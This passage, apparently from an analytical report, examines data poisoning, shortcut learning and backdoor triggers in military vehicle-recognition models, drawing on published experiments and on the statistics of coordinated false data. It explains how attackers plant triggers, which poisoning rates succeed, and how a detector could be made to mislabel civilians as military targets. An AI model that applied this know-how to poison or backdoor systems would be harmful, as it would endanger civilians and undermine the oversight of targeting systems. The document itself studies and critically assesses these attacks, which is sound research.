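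The result is surprisingly strong. By the paper's figures, the training set held roughly 290 trucks, so the attacker relabelled only about a sixth of them. Perhaps the model had not learned such a rare class well to begin with. It would be good to repeat the experiment on other data before relying on the figure of 48.

These experiments tested classifiers. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that such attacks transfer directly to object detectors, where an attacker may target either the bounding box or the class label.

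### A limit that applies to every learner

Kearns and Li proved in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that no learner can guarantee an error rate below e unless the malicious share of its training data is below e/(1 + e). This limit is about 9.1% for an error rate of 10% and about 0.99% for an error rate of 1%.

The proof works by making two different worlds look identical to the learner. Diochnos gives a simplified version, which trucks can illustrate. Suppose that a share e of all vehicles are flatbeds of one type, and that nobody disputes what the others are. In one world the flatbeds are military, and in the other they are civilian. The attacker controls a share m of the training examples and uses all of them to show flatbeds with the wrong label. Honest flatbeds then make up (1 − m)e of the data and false ones make up m. These shares are equal when

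m = e/(1 + e)

At that point half the flatbeds are labeled civilian and half military, whichever world is real. The learner can only guess, and if it guesses wrong it misclassifies every flatbed, which gives an error of e. Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help, because the number of false examples grows in proportion to the number of honest ones.

The theorem limits what can be guaranteed for any learner, including a deep network, whatever its architecture or computing power. But a guarantee has to hold for every mix of vehicles and every attacker. On a particular dataset, against an attacker with limited knowledge, a network trained on 1% poisoned data may have an error well below 1%.

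A network is not necessarily safe when the poisoned share is below the limit, because the theorem's condition is necessary for a guarantee but not sufficient. An attacker who can alter honest examples needs fewer poisoned examples than one who can only add them, since each flipped label removes a true example and adds a false one. This is why slightly more than e/2 was enough in the flatbed example above.

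Another difficulty for targeting is that the error e is an average over all vehicles. A model with an error guaranteed to be below 1% could still misclassify every ambulance if ambulances made up less than 1% of the traffic.

Guarantees are weaker still when the attacker targets one particular case. In *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*, Hanneke and Mahmoody (2022) studied an attacker who knows which test example he wants the model to get wrong. The best error rate a learner can guarantee then grows in proportion to the poisoned share of the data multiplied by the model class's VC dimension. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is, as the size of the largest set of examples that its models can label in every possible way. This result assumes that some model in the class fits the honest data perfectly. Without that assumption, Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025)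 found in *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* that the extra error grows roughly with the square root of the same product. If the product is 0.01, its square root is 0.1, so the guarantee is considerably worse. Large networks have such high VC dimensions that these formulas guarantee nothing for them even when only a small share of the data is poisoned, though the formulas don't measure how often a real attack would succeed.

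*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) shows that the best achievable error against this kind of malicious data halves if the learner may answer at random, with probabilities it has learned. With a malicious share of 10%, the error falls from about 11.1% to 5.6%. The paper also shows that the worst case for fixed answers depends on a single example that appears many times. Without such repeats, fixed answers can do about as well as random ones. Photographs of trucks seldom repeat exactly, so the identical flatbeds in the proof are a harsher case than real data. But the improvement comes from a specially designed algorithm, and ordinary network training may not achieve it.

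### When the background gives the answer

A model can also misidentify objects when every training label is correct. In *shortcut learning*, a model relies on something that merely accompanies the right answer in the training data. If all the pictures of military trucks come from a gravel test range and all the civilian ones from paved streets, the model can reduce its loss by recognising gravel. It will then do well on test pictures from the same places and badly elsewhere.

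A neural network can often identify a vehicle in the MSTAR images from the ground around it. MSTAR is a set of radar images of military vehicles that American defence agencies collected in the 1990s and researchers still use as a standard test. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) blanked out the centre of each image, where the vehicle is, and trained a network on the narrow frame of ground that remained. The network picked the correct vehicle out of ten 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing and 99.1% with the whole image.

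Researchers have warned about the background in MSTAR since 2004. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, measured its influence with Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among contributors. In eight networks, the ground around the vehicle accounted for 27% to 50% of the contribution to correct answers. All the scenes are flat grassland, but the vegetation's height and wetness affect radar echoes, and the strength of the background differs between vehicle types. The networks evidently learned those differences. Zhang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *SRAW-Attack*, a study of evasion, also show a network concentrating more on the background than on the vehicle.

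Recognition can fail when the location changes. Shaya trained a network on two simple scenes from a newer collection covering 40 types of civilian vehicle, then tested it on three cluttered scenes. Accuracy fell from 96.8% on the training scenes to 22.8% on the new ones. Removing the surroundings from the training and test images raised accuracy on the new scenes to 30.8%, so the background misled the network but explains only a small part of the drop. A model already trained on about 180,000 radar images relied on the background even more and didn't solve the problem.

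Viewing angle can become a shortcut too. In another test, Shaya trained a network on pictures of most vehicle types from the test angle but left out ten types. When the nearest training angle for those ten was 45 degrees away, the network recognised them only 9% of the time, compared with 22.4% when its training included no vehicles at all from the test angle. It had apparently learned that any vehicle at that angle must be one of the types it was shown there. A system like this would give an unknown vehicle the name of a known one instead of reporting it as unknown.

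These shortcuts all arose by accident, but an attacker could create one through clean-label poisoning, by making some feature of the background match the label throughout the training set.

### A planted shortcut in radar images

In April 2026, Scharf, Trenti and colleagues tried this on MSTAR in *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification*. They used images of eight types of military vehicle, shrank them to 32 by 32 pixels, and randomly split them into 6,626 for training and 2,840 for testing. Their model was a tensor network, a compact model that uses mathematics from quantum physics. Trained on the original images, it classified 99.05% of the test images correctly.

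In the first experiment, the researchers changed one background pixel in every image so that its brightness depended on the vehicle type, with a little random variation. In the second, they added a faint speckle pattern, different for each vehicle type, to the whole background but not the vehicle. The altered images looked almost the same as the originals. The researchers then tested each model on images with the same alteration and on the original ones.

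| Training images | Accuracy on altered test images | Accuracy on original test images |
|---|---|---|
| Original | not applicable | 99.05% |
| One background pixel altered | 99.3% | 92.68% |
| Background speckle added | 99.86% | 82.18% |

Errors on the original images rose from about 27 to 208 with the altered pixel and to 506 with the speckle. But a developer whose test images contained the same alteration would have seen accuracy go up.

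Scharf and colleagues demonstrate one advantage of tensor networks, which is that damage from poisoning is easy to see. One can calculate how much each pixel matters to the model without any test data, and the altered pixel stood out clearly. They did not run the same attack on an ordinary neural network for comparison. They also present tensor networks as robust to poisoning, which the drop in accuracy doesn't support.

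The experiment also differs from battlefield conditions. The vehicle is always in the centre of the image, so a given pixel always shows background and has the same position relative to the vehicle. In a wide scene, vehicles could appear anywhere, so a fixed pixel would be a much less reliable clue for a detector. One pixel is also about a thousandth of a 32-by-32 image but a much smaller fraction of a full radar scene.

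Splitting the images at random probably makes all three models look better than they are. Shaya avoids such splits because MSTAR has nearly identical images of the same vehicle from neighbouring directions, and a random split puts some in training and others in the test. The "original" test images also share MSTAR's natural background shortcut, so accuracy in a new place could be much lower. All eight types are military, so the results can't show how often the model would mistake a civilian truck for a tank.

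The attacker in this experiment altered every training image, so the results may not hold if only 1% are poisoned. Changing every file in a guarded military dataset would probably take an insider. An opponent could more easily create a misleading pattern in the scenes being photographed, for instance by always parking launchers beside farm buildings while the other side is collecting pictures. The model might then associate farms with launchers, although no published experiment appears to have tested this with real vehicles.

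An investigator who found a model misidentifying trucks in a new province would first have to consider whether the change of scenery, rather than tampering, had caused the errors. An ordinary change of scenery lowered accuracy by 74 points in Shaya's experiment, while deliberate tampering lowered it by at most 17 points in the experiment by Scharf and colleagues.

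## Hidden triggers that make a model err on cue

The speckle that Scharf and colleagues added to every training image degraded their model's performance on ordinary radar images, so a test on untouched data would have exposed the damage. Such a test would largely miss a *backdoor*, a learned rule that makes a model err only when a particular pattern, the *trigger*, is present. The trigger might be a painted symbol, an everyday object or a faint change in an image's brightness. Without it, the model behaves almost like an unpoisoned one. An attacker who had planted a backdoor in a targeting model could therefore decide much later when and where it should fail.

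Researchers judge a backdoor mainly by its *attack success rate*, the share of attacked inputs on which the model gives the answer the attacker wanted. They also measure how well the model does on clean inputs, because a large drop would reveal the attack.

### How a pattern becomes evidence

A simple model that adds up evidence shows how the rule forms. The evidence from the truck itself is w·x, a weighted sum of features such as its shape and wheels. The variable t is 1 if the trigger is in the picture and 0 if it isn't, and v is the weight the model gives to the trigger.

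score = w·x + v·t

probability of "military" = p = 1/(1 + e^(−score))

With the −ln p loss, each training example changes v by an amount proportional to (y − p) × t, where y is 1 for the label "military" and 0 for "civilian". Clean pictures have t = 0, so they leave v unchanged. A poisoned picture shows a civilian truck with the trigger and the label "military", so y and t are both 1 and the change is proportional to 1 − p. This is always positive, so each poisoned picture raises v.

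An ordinary civilian truck might have a score of −3, which gives it a 4.7% probability of being military. Once v has reached 6, adding the trigger raises the truck's score to 3 and the probability to 95.3%, but the score is still −3 without the trigger.

The poisoned pictures also change w, because they attach a false label to ordinary civilian trucks. These changes are also proportional to 1 − p, so they shrink as the model learns to predict the false label from the trigger. Behaviour on clean pictures therefore barely changes, provided the model can easily detect the trigger. If the trigger is too small or faint, the false labels keep changing w, and the model starts to misidentify civilian trucks that carry no trigger.

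A backdoor can also work with far fewer false examples than an attack on the boundary between civilian and military trucks, where thousands of correctly labelled trucks counteract the change. Correct labels barely counteract a backdoor as long as its pattern is rare in honest data. If honest civilian trucks often carry the pattern, their labels lower v again, and when true and false labels are equally common among trucks with the pattern, the model can do no better than 50% on them.

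A neural network has no separate input indicating whether the trigger is present, so it must first learn to recognise the pattern from pixels. *DeBackdoor*, a 2025 paper on detecting backdoors, explains that the model learns the trigger as a strong feature of the class the attacker chose.

### Why a clean test set can't reveal it

In the truck example, the model with v = 6 and the model with v = 0 give identical answers to every clean picture, so no clean test set, however large, can distinguish them. Real poisoned networks match clean ones only approximately on clean pictures, but attackers aim for a close match. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2017) lists normal performance on clean test data among the attacker's goals, along with a success rate of, for example, more than 90% on inputs with the trigger.

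Testers can't try every possible trigger pattern. A five-by-five square of black and white pixels has 2²⁵ versions, or about 34 million, before counting changes in colour, size or position. But a network may also respond to a rough likeness of the trigger, so testers may not need to find the exact pattern.

Test pictures held back from the same poisoned dataset are no help either, because those that contain the trigger carry the attacker's labels.

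### Room for a second rule

The backdoor in the example does not reduce the model's accuracy on clean pictures because every value of v fits them equally well. The attacker's examples then determine v. In a doctoral thesis, *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science*, Manoj (2025) develops a theory that connects backdoors to a model's "memorization capacity", roughly its ability to fit arbitrary answers on unusual inputs and still classify normal ones correctly. The simplest case is a linear model with more adjustable weights than the honest data can determine, as in the truck example.

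A model without spare capacity would have to misclassify some clean images to learn the trigger, and a test on clean images could then detect the loss of accuracy. Modern image networks have millions of parameters and usually have enough spare capacity to avoid this. The theory also fits the finding by Gupta and colleagues that larger models are easier to poison on small groups of examples.

Using a smaller network to guard against backdoors would probably make the model worse at recognizing rare targets, because the capacity that can store a backdoor also lets a network learn to recognize a rare launcher from a few dozen pictures. Having room for a backdoor doesn't guarantee that ordinary training will produce one, so the theory can't predict how often a particular attack will succeed.

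### From false labels to correct ones

BadNets, a 2017 paper by Gu and colleagues, introduced the basic attack. They added a small patch to some training images and changed those images' labels to a class of their choice. After training, the network assigned that class to any image with the patch.

In the same year Chen, Liu and colleagues showed, using face recognition, that an attacker doesn't need to know the network's design or see the rest of its training data. Around 50 poisoned images in a set of about 600,000 were enough to make the model accept people wearing a certain pattern as someone else more than 90% of the time. The pattern could be a real pair of reading glasses, and a different pair didn't set off the backdoor. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020), which tested seven everyday objects as triggers, describes earlier results with real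 glasses as mixed and based on a small set of images.

A careful annotator could catch BadNets, because the poisoned images have wrong labels. In clean-label poisoning, the labels are correct. In a military version, the trigger would appear only on real military trucks labelled "military truck". This makes the trigger harder to learn, because the model already recognises the truck, so in the formula p is close to 1 and the push on v is close to zero. Clean-label attacks therefore alter the pictures to make the object harder to recognise, so that the model relies more on the trigger. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, traces this approach to papers from 2019 and 2020 by Turner, Tsipras and Madry and by Saha and colleagues.

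Someone who checks only whether each label matches its picture will find nothing wrong. But the alterations must be too slight for a person to notice, and they must survive whatever the developer does to the images before training. Liezenga and colleagues have argued that such invisible changes are also difficult to get into well-guarded military data.

Triggers have since become more varied. *CIS-BA* (2025) describes attacks set off by an object's angle of rotation or by a combination of objects in one scene. Neither uses a patch that an inspector could spot, but few kinds of object appear at odd angles in real life, which limits the rotation trigger.

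### Four ways to mislead a detector

A backdoor can make an object detector invent or miss objects as well as mislabel them. In *BadDet*, Chan, Dong and colleagues (2022) planted backdoors with four different effects in two widely used detectors, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3. They used two public collections of everyday pictures, VOC and COCO, and a small chessboard as the trigger. The backdoors were meant to make the detectors report people who weren't there, label other objects as "person", or miss people who were there.

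| Effect of the trigger | Training images poisoned | Success rate | Battlefield equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invents an object | 10% | 95–98% | A box marked "launcher" on an empty yard |
| Changes the class of the object beside it | 30% | 59–88% | A farm truck classified as military, or a tank as a civilian lorry |
| Changes the class of every object in the image | 30% | 47–76% | A whole line of civilian cars classified as military |
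| Makes the object beside it vanish | 20% | 55–80% | A real launcher without a box |

The model produces a false positive when it detects a launcher that isn't there or classifies civilian vehicles as military ones. It produces a false negative when it misses a real launcher and, in practice, when it classifies a tank as a lorry.

Making the model detect an object that wasn't there was easiest, probably because it only has to recognise the trigger. To hide a person, it has to learn to ignore someone who is plainly visible when the trigger is present. Chan and colleagues checked that the chessboard trigger wasn't just covering people up, and found that an unpoisoned detector lost fewer than 5% of them with the trigger in place. On images without the trigger, the poisoned detectors scored less than 10% below normal.

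A trigger that hides an object in most individual frames is less likely to keep it hidden throughout a video. If a trigger hides a launcher in 90% of frames and each frame is an independent trial, the chance that the launcher stays hidden for ten frames in a row is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. At 60% per frame, the chance is 0.6%. The real chances are higher because neighbouring frames look alike. Still, a trigger must work in nearly every frame to keep a launcher hidden, whereas a single frame may be enough to put a false box on an operator's screen.

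A trigger is easiest to use on objects the attacker controls. An army can put one on its own vehicles to hide them or pass them off as civilian. To make an opponent attack civilians or the opponent's own troops, the attacker would have to place the trigger on or near their vehicles, or pick a pattern those vehicles already carry. The backdoor is harder to plant if that pattern is also common in the unpoisoned training data.

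Chan and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor passes from a pretrained detector to a model built on it, which is how an army is most likely to acquire one unknowingly. They trained detectors on poisoned COCO images and then fine-tuned them on clean VOC images. The trigger still made the detectors report nonexistent people 92% to 94% of the time and miss real people 51% to 63% of the time. It mostly stopped changing objects' classes, succeeding only 14% to 18% of the time. But both datasets contained people, and a backdoor tied to "person" might work less well in a detector retrained to recognise only tanks and launchers.

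Later tests have cast doubt on some of these figures. *BadDet+* (2026) repeated several attacks on COCO with three detectors. The BadDet trigger still produced the wrong class more than 99% of the time, but the correct detection also remained for 45% to 76% of objects. On a targeting screen, one vehicle might then have two boxes, labelled "civilian car" and "military truck", which would give the operator a reason to look again. Other researchers' methods for making objects vanish had success rates mostly between 29% and 62% on the two older detectors, but one reached 98% on the third, a newer model called DINO. *Backdoor Mitigation in Object Detection via Adversarial Fine-Tuning* (2026) summarizes the retest as showing that such methods fail to hide objects reliably, which the DINO result doesn't support.

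### The experiment with military vehicles

Liezenga and colleagues at TNO ran the closest public test of a backdoor in a targeting model. They collected 1,456 pictures from public sources, with 2,438 objects labelled as civilian cars, military trucks or military tanks. They then tried BadDet's third effect, in which one trigger changes the class of every object in the image, and chose "military truck" as the new class.

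The researchers used YOLOv3 and YOLOv10, an older and a newer version of a popular fast detector, both pretrained on other data. They placed a colourful square patch in the top left corner of 20%, 30% or 40% of the training pictures and changed the labels in those pictures to "military truck". The patch was 10 to 50 pixels across, in pictures of 320 by 320 pixels. After fine-tuning, they tested each detector on clean pictures and on pictures that all contained the patch.

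They scored each detector on clean pictures with F1, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of real objects it finds. A perfect score is 100. The table gives the range of success rates across the nine patch sizes, and the F1 score on clean pictures for the patch size that succeeded most often.

| Detector | Pictures poisoned | Attack success rate | Clean F1 at highest success |
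|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 0% | – | 94.2 |
| YOLOv3 | 30% | 17.3–28.9% | 80.1 |
| YOLOv3 | 40% | 35.0–52.2% | 71.5 |
| YOLOv10 | 0% | – | 94.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 20% | 5.2–10.0% | 87.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 30% | 17.3–39.4% | 79.9 |
| YOLOv10 | 40% | 37.1–49.5% | 69.1 |

These results are much weaker than BadDet's. With 30% of the pictures poisoned, Liezenga and colleagues reached 28.9%, while Chan and colleagues had reached about 48% on COCO and 76% on VOC with the same attack on YOLOv3. Liezenga and colleagues reached 52.2% only when they poisoned 40% of the pictures, and the clean score had then fallen by almost 23 points, a drop that a developer with a trustworthy test set would almost certainly notice.

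The patch may not have caused most of the errors. In many cases, the detectors misclassified pictures without the patch as "military truck" about as often as pictures with it, and sometimes more often. The effect of a trigger is the error rate with it minus the error rate without it. If a detector wrongly reported military trucks in 40% of pictures with the patch and 35% of those without, the patch would account for only 5 percentage points. The study doesn't give this difference for each setting, and readers can't calculate it from the published success rates.

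Patch size didn't seem to matter either. If the detectors had learned to rely on the patch, a larger one should have worked better, at least up to a point. Yet the best result for YOLOv10 at 30% came from the smallest patch, which covered a thousandth of the picture, and the next best patch size was more than 15 points behind. That 39.4% may owe a good deal to chance. Liezenga and colleagues suspect that the false labels caused most of the effect. In terms of the truck example, the detectors probably didn't learn a large v, so the false labels kept changing w. This would make the result ordinary label poisoning, which is cruder than a backdoor and easier to notice.

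The success rate also combines errors with very different consequences. Misidentifying a civilian car as a "military truck" may get its passengers killed, but a tank misidentified as a "military truck" is still a military target. The average doesn't show what share of the errors were of each kind.

The experiment doesn't prove that military detectors are safe. The dataset is small, and most of its pictures show large vehicles from ground level, while drone images usually show small ones from above. Liezenga and colleagues used a corner patch that has to affect objects elsewhere in the picture, which was one of the less successful attacks in BadDet. They didn't test the most successful one, which makes a detector detect objects that aren't there. They also warn that clean-label attacks would be more dangerous if someone adapted them to detectors. Researchers have already begun to do so. *Robust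 Backdoor Attacks on Object Detection in Real World* (Qian, Ji and colleagues, 2023) cites an attack on detectors in which every label stays correct.

The experiment undermines the assumption that an attack's success rate on one model will carry over to another. Fifty poisoned images in 600,000 were enough for a face classifier, but poisoning a fifth of this dataset produced a success rate of at most 10%.

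### Satellite and radar images

According to *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform* (Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi, 2022), Brewer and colleagues were the first to try backdoors on satellite images. Their trigger, a plain white square of 25 by 25 pixels, significantly impaired a scene-classification model but was visible to anyone who looked at the poisoned images.

Dräger and colleagues wanted a trigger that people wouldn't notice. They used a wavelet transform to separate each image into its broad patterns of light and dark and its fine detail. They then mixed a little of a second image's broad pattern into the first and left the fine detail unchanged. The result looks almost the same as the original. They tested the method on four public datasets, for labeling both whole scenes and individual pixels, and reported high success rates.

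The first trigger, a 25-pixel square, would be 7.5 metres wide in an image where each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground. An army could paint it on a roof, but an analyst could see it both on the ground and in the training data. Nobody can paint the second trigger, a faint change in brightness across an entire satellite scene, so an attacker would have to alter the image file after the satellite had taken the picture and before the model received it.

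Work on radar is more recent. *Noise-Aware and Dynamically Adaptive Federated Defense Framework for SAR Image Target Recognition* (2026) tests backdoors on the MSTAR images and on OpenSARShip, a set of radar images of ships. It deals with federated learning, in which several organisations train one model together but keep their own data. This could appeal to allies who don't want to share classified images, but no participant can inspect the others' training data.

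In those tests, between one and five of ten participants are malicious, and each poisons 10% to 50% of its own images. If all ten held equal amounts of data, poisoned images would make up between 1% and 25% of the total. The trigger is a patch of three by three pixels that imitates a small, very bright radar reflection, and the attackers blend it into the image by computer. An opponent in the field would have to produce a similar signal with a real metal reflector, whose brightness would depend on the direction of the radar beam. Tests on edited images don't measure how well a model would recognise that signal.

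### Distance, weather and viewpoint

Most of these experiments add the trigger digitally to a finished image, at a size and place the researcher has chosen. A real trigger has to be captured by a camera. A panel one metre wide spans 20 pixels when each pixel represents 5 centimetres, but only about three when each represents 30. Doubling the camera's distance leaves the panel with a quarter as many pixels. A flat panel on a roof also looks half as long when the camera views it at 60 degrees from the vertical.

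The review *AI Security for Geoscience and Remote Sensing* (Xu, Bai and colleagues, 2022) reports that the geometry of the viewpoint and changes in the scene over time are the two main obstacles to physical attacks on satellite-image models. The work it discusses on this point concerns evasion. A backdoor's trigger faces the same obstacles, but the attacker can prepare the model for some of the variation in advance.

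Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) show in *DETOUR* how much this preparation matters. They trained a detector with a trigger that always appeared in the top left corner, then moved the trigger to 144 positions across the image. On average, it worked about 4% of the time. Even within a small area around the original corner, the average was 13% for the smallest trigger and 51% for the largest. A trigger 50 pixels wide worked in up to 87% of cases at its training size, and noticeably less often when they enlarged or shrank it.

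Liu and colleagues then pasted photographs of a mug, taken from several angles, into the training pictures at different sizes and positions. This trigger worked across the image. In BadDet, success rates likewise hardly changed when the trigger appeared at random positions in both training and testing. A backdoor thus seems to tolerate roughly the variation that the poisoned examples contained. An attacker would therefore need to plant a more varied, and perhaps larger, set of examples without knowing exactly how the object will appear in the opponent's drone footage.

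*Detector Collapse* (2024) tested triggers in front of a real camera and counted successes over 100 frames. Fixed patterns lost much of their effect as the angle and distance changed. A real basketball kept working from various angles and distances after the model was trained on many slightly different pictures of it. Natural objects therefore look more promising as triggers than printed patterns, although a common object would also set off the backdoor by accident.

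Qian and colleagues designed an attack that adjusts the trigger to the size of the person. With 10% of the training data poisoned, it hid people from the detector in 86% of cases on COCO, compared with 20% for their version of BadDet. They then trained a version of their attack to withstand interference and tested it under simulated weather and camera problems. Its success rate fell only slightly with rain, from 79% in the lightest to 76% in the heaviest. It stayed above 80% under moderate motion blur but dropped to 34% and then 15% as the blur grew worse. When they changed the strength of the colours to imitate different lighting, the success rate ranged from 38% to 68%.

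The attacker in this experiment controls the whole training process and offers the model for download. The experiment therefore shows a risk of using pretrained models from untrusted sources. It is weaker evidence about an enemy who can only add pictures to someone else's dataset, because that enemy couldn't add the special training that made the trigger robust.

Physical backdoors have worked outside the laboratory. *Physical Backdoor Attacks to Lane Detection Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2022) tested poisoned lane-detection models on two real vehicles and found that the trigger worked at several distances. One vehicle mistook a right turn for a left turn, even though the poisoned training pictures had correct labels. A car's camera sits at a fixed height and looks along a road, so the trigger always appears in much the same way, whereas a drone may circle a vehicle at changing heights.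 No public study appears to have tested a backdoor with real military vehicles filmed from the air.

A related form of clean-label poisoning needs no trigger, because one particular object is the cue. The attacker slightly alters other training pictures so that the model misclassifies that object. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Generalizable Targeted Data Poisoning against Varying Physical Objects*, tested this on 20 real cars, each photographed about 100 times through a full turn. When the attacker had only one photograph of the target car, an older method mostly failed on views outside the range of angles that photograph came from.

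In the next test, the attacker had ten photographs of each car and could change 1% of CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures. On views the attacker hadn't seen, the older method succeeded in 64% of cases on average across four networks, and an improved version reached 83%. With five other objects, photographed in two places under different light, it succeeded in 55%. An opponent could normally photograph his own truck from ten angles without trouble, so this part of the attack is realistic. It is much less realistic to assume that he knows the training set of a classified model.

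The attack also depended on technical details that an outsider would have to guess. The improved version's success rate with one network dropped from 90% to 34% when the developer left out the random changes to training pictures, known as data augmentation, that the attacker had expected. Compressing the training pictures as JPEG files reduced the success rate to 0.07%, but also lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary pictures from 92% to 84%. Drone video is usually compressed on its way to the ground. That compression could disturb an alteration made beforehand, but not one that an insider makes later to the stored pictures.

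## Why coordinated false data defeats a system that trusts numbers

Fifty pictures among 600,000 were enough to plant a backdoor in a face-recognition model, because all fifty taught the same false association and almost nothing in the other pictures contradicted it. Training programs treat agreement between examples as evidence, and so do programs that combine intelligence reports. This is reasonable if the examples or reports are independent, meaning that a mistake in one doesn't make the same mistake in another more likely. An attacker who supplies several examples or reports can make them agree.

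### Four reports about one building

Bayes' rule is the usual way to combine reports, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds that a building is military are the chance that it is divided by the chance that it isn't. Each report multiplies these odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the report is if the building is military than if it isn't.

Suppose 1% of the buildings in a district are military, so the odds for any one of them start at 1 to 99. Four reports call a certain building military, and each is five times likelier if that is true. If the reports are independent, the odds become

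(1/99) × 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625/99, or about 6.3 to 1

which is a chance of about 86%. If all four copy one honest source, they contain only one report's worth of evidence, and the odds are 5 to 99. If an attacker planted all four and would have done so whatever the building was, they contain no evidence at all.

| Origin of the four reports | Combined likelihood ratio | Chance that the building is military |
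|---|---|---|
| Four independent sources | 625 | 86% |
| One honest source that all four copy | 5 | 5% |
| An attacker, regardless of the truth | 1 | 1% |

The reports may read the same in all three cases, and a program that only multiplies the ratios will get 86% each time. Copying can happen without an attacker, as when a news article repeats an informant's claim and a database entry then cites the article. The same recognition model may also label two video feeds.

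An analyst seldom knows which row of the table applies, but even a slight chance that the data was planted should greatly change the answer. Suppose an honest source calls a military building military half the time and a civilian one 10% of the time, which gives the same ratio of five. Suppose an attacker also targets 1% of buildings, regardless of their use, and makes every source call them military. The chance of four matching reports is then 0.99 × 0.5⁴ + 0.01, or about 7.2%, for a military building, and 0.99 × 0.1⁴ + 0.01, or about 1.0%, for a civilian one. The combined ratio drops from 625 to about 7, and the chance that the building is military from 86% to less than 7%.

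More matching reports would lower the chance that the building is military. That chance is about 12% when two out of two reports match, but 1.1% when ten out of ten do, because honest sources are so rarely unanimous that planted reports become by far the more likely explanation. A program that assumes the reports are independent would be almost certain after ten matches that the building was military.

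### The same assumption in training

Averaging the loss during training also treats the examples as independent. The loss for each example is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the example's label. Adding these losses is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, and the product is the probability of the whole set of labels only if the examples are independent. A hundred frames from one drone flight past one truck therefore count as a hundred separate observations. If an analyst mislabels the truck once and software copies the label to every frame, the training program receives a hundred false labels that agree. A decoy that stands in a field for a month can have the same effect.

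Developers can easily remove exact duplicates, but it is much harder to recognise that differently worded reports came from one forger. *Statistical Collusion by Collectives on Learning Platforms* (2025) also points out that a group may be able to sway a learning algorithm that withstands any single adversary.

### Averages, medians and joint training

Some methods of combining data are much easier to corrupt than others. Suppose nine reconnaissance teams estimate the number of vehicles in a depot, and the honest estimates range from 18 to 22 and average 20. If one team reports 1,000, the average of the nine rises to about 129. A single false contributor can move an average to any value by reporting a number extreme enough.

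The median, the middle value when the estimates are in order, stays between 18 and 22. It stays within the honest range even if four of the nine teams lie, although four very high reports can push it to the top of that range. If five teams lie, the attacker can set the median to any value.

The median also helps, though less, against false data that looks ordinary. In the earlier truck example, false labels lowered the "military" average from 4 to 3.2, but the median would have fallen only to about 3.7. A threshold based on medians would misclassify 3.3% of civilian trucks, compared with 5.5% for one based on averages.

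Several units or allies can train a model jointly by federated learning. Each participant calculates an update, a list of proposed changes to the model's parameters, and a coordinator usually averages the updates. Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning*, analysed how far a coordinated group can steer training that proceeds in such steps. If the group sees the current model at each step and can adapt its data, it can steer training to any model it chooses, provided that updates from the honest data don't oppose the change too strongly along the way. Hardt and colleagues note that federated learning typically gives participants this access.

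A group with a share α of the data must push (1 − α)/α times as strongly as the honest participants to cancel their influence. A group with a tenth of the data must push nine times as strongly. The coordinator can therefore limit the damage by capping the size of each contribution or by taking the median of the proposed changes to each parameter.

*Crowding Out the Noise* (Solanki, Bhange and colleagues, 2025) tested a related method that developers use to protect privacy. The method caps the influence of each training example and adds random noise to every training step. On several datasets, this made it harder, but not impossible, for a coordinated group to influence the model. The noise also makes the model less accurate.

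Robust methods can also suppress honest information. If only one ally has pictures of vehicles in deep snow, its updates will differ from everyone else's, and a median may discard them as though they were an attack. A median is also guaranteed to hold only while fewer than half the participants are corrupt, whatever the cause. If five of nine allies start from the same poisoned pretrained model or buy labels from the same careless contractor, they may outvote the other four without any of them meaning harm. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, call a similar problem "algorithmic monoculture". They worry that commanders who all rely on similar AI systems lose the variety of views that would help them recognise deception.

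### How small a coordinated group can be

Hardt and colleagues wrote about gig workers who want to influence the software that ranks them. The paper's main strategy works the same way as a backdoor, although the researchers don't regard such groups as attackers. Members add a signal to their own data, such as an unusual character in a résumé, and give all of that data the same label, so that the trained model will give that label to anything with the signal.

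Their theorem sets a minimum for how often this succeeds:

S(α) ≥ 1 − [(1 − α)/α] × ξ × [(1 − ε)Δ + ε]/(1 − 2ε)

- S(α) is the success rate, the share of ordinary inputs that receive the group's label once someone adds the signal to them.
- α is the group's share of the training data, which in an attack is the poisoning rate.
- ξ is the largest share of the ordinary data that may already contain the signal.
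- Δ measures the competition from other labels. It is the greatest lead that any other label has over the group's label in ordinary data with the signal, and it lies between 0 and 1.
- ε measures how far the learner falls short of an ideal one, which always chooses the likeliest label. For an ideal learner ε is 0.

In August 2024, Hardt and colleagues corrected the part of their analysis that involves ε. The formula here follows the restatement in *Sync or Sink* (Karan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025). With an ideal learner, it simplifies to 1 − [(1 − α)/α] × ξ × Δ.

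The bound can be understood as a vote among only the examples that contain the signal. The group's examples all count toward one label, and the few ordinary examples that happen to contain the signal may count against it. All other examples, however numerous, have no effect. If the signal occurs in 0.01% of ordinary pictures and Δ is 1, a group with 0.1% of the data will succeed at least 90% of the time against an ideal learner. If the signal occurs in 1% of ordinary pictures, the theorem gives no guarantee for a group of that size, and a group would need about 9% of the data to have the same guarantee.

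To test the theory, Hardt and colleagues trained a language model to list the skills in résumés from a platform for freelancers. A group that controlled fewer than 125 of the 25,000 training résumés could steer the model consistently. When the group could change the text but not the labels, it needed to control about 10% of the résumés that already had the target label. Even then, it could get the target skill onto the model's list but not reliably to the top.

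Randomly changing some of the other labels made the text-only strategy much more successful. This fits the theory because random labels weaken the competition that Δ measures. Careless annotators may do little damage on their own, as the earlier examples of random mistakes showed, but they can make a coordinated attack easier.

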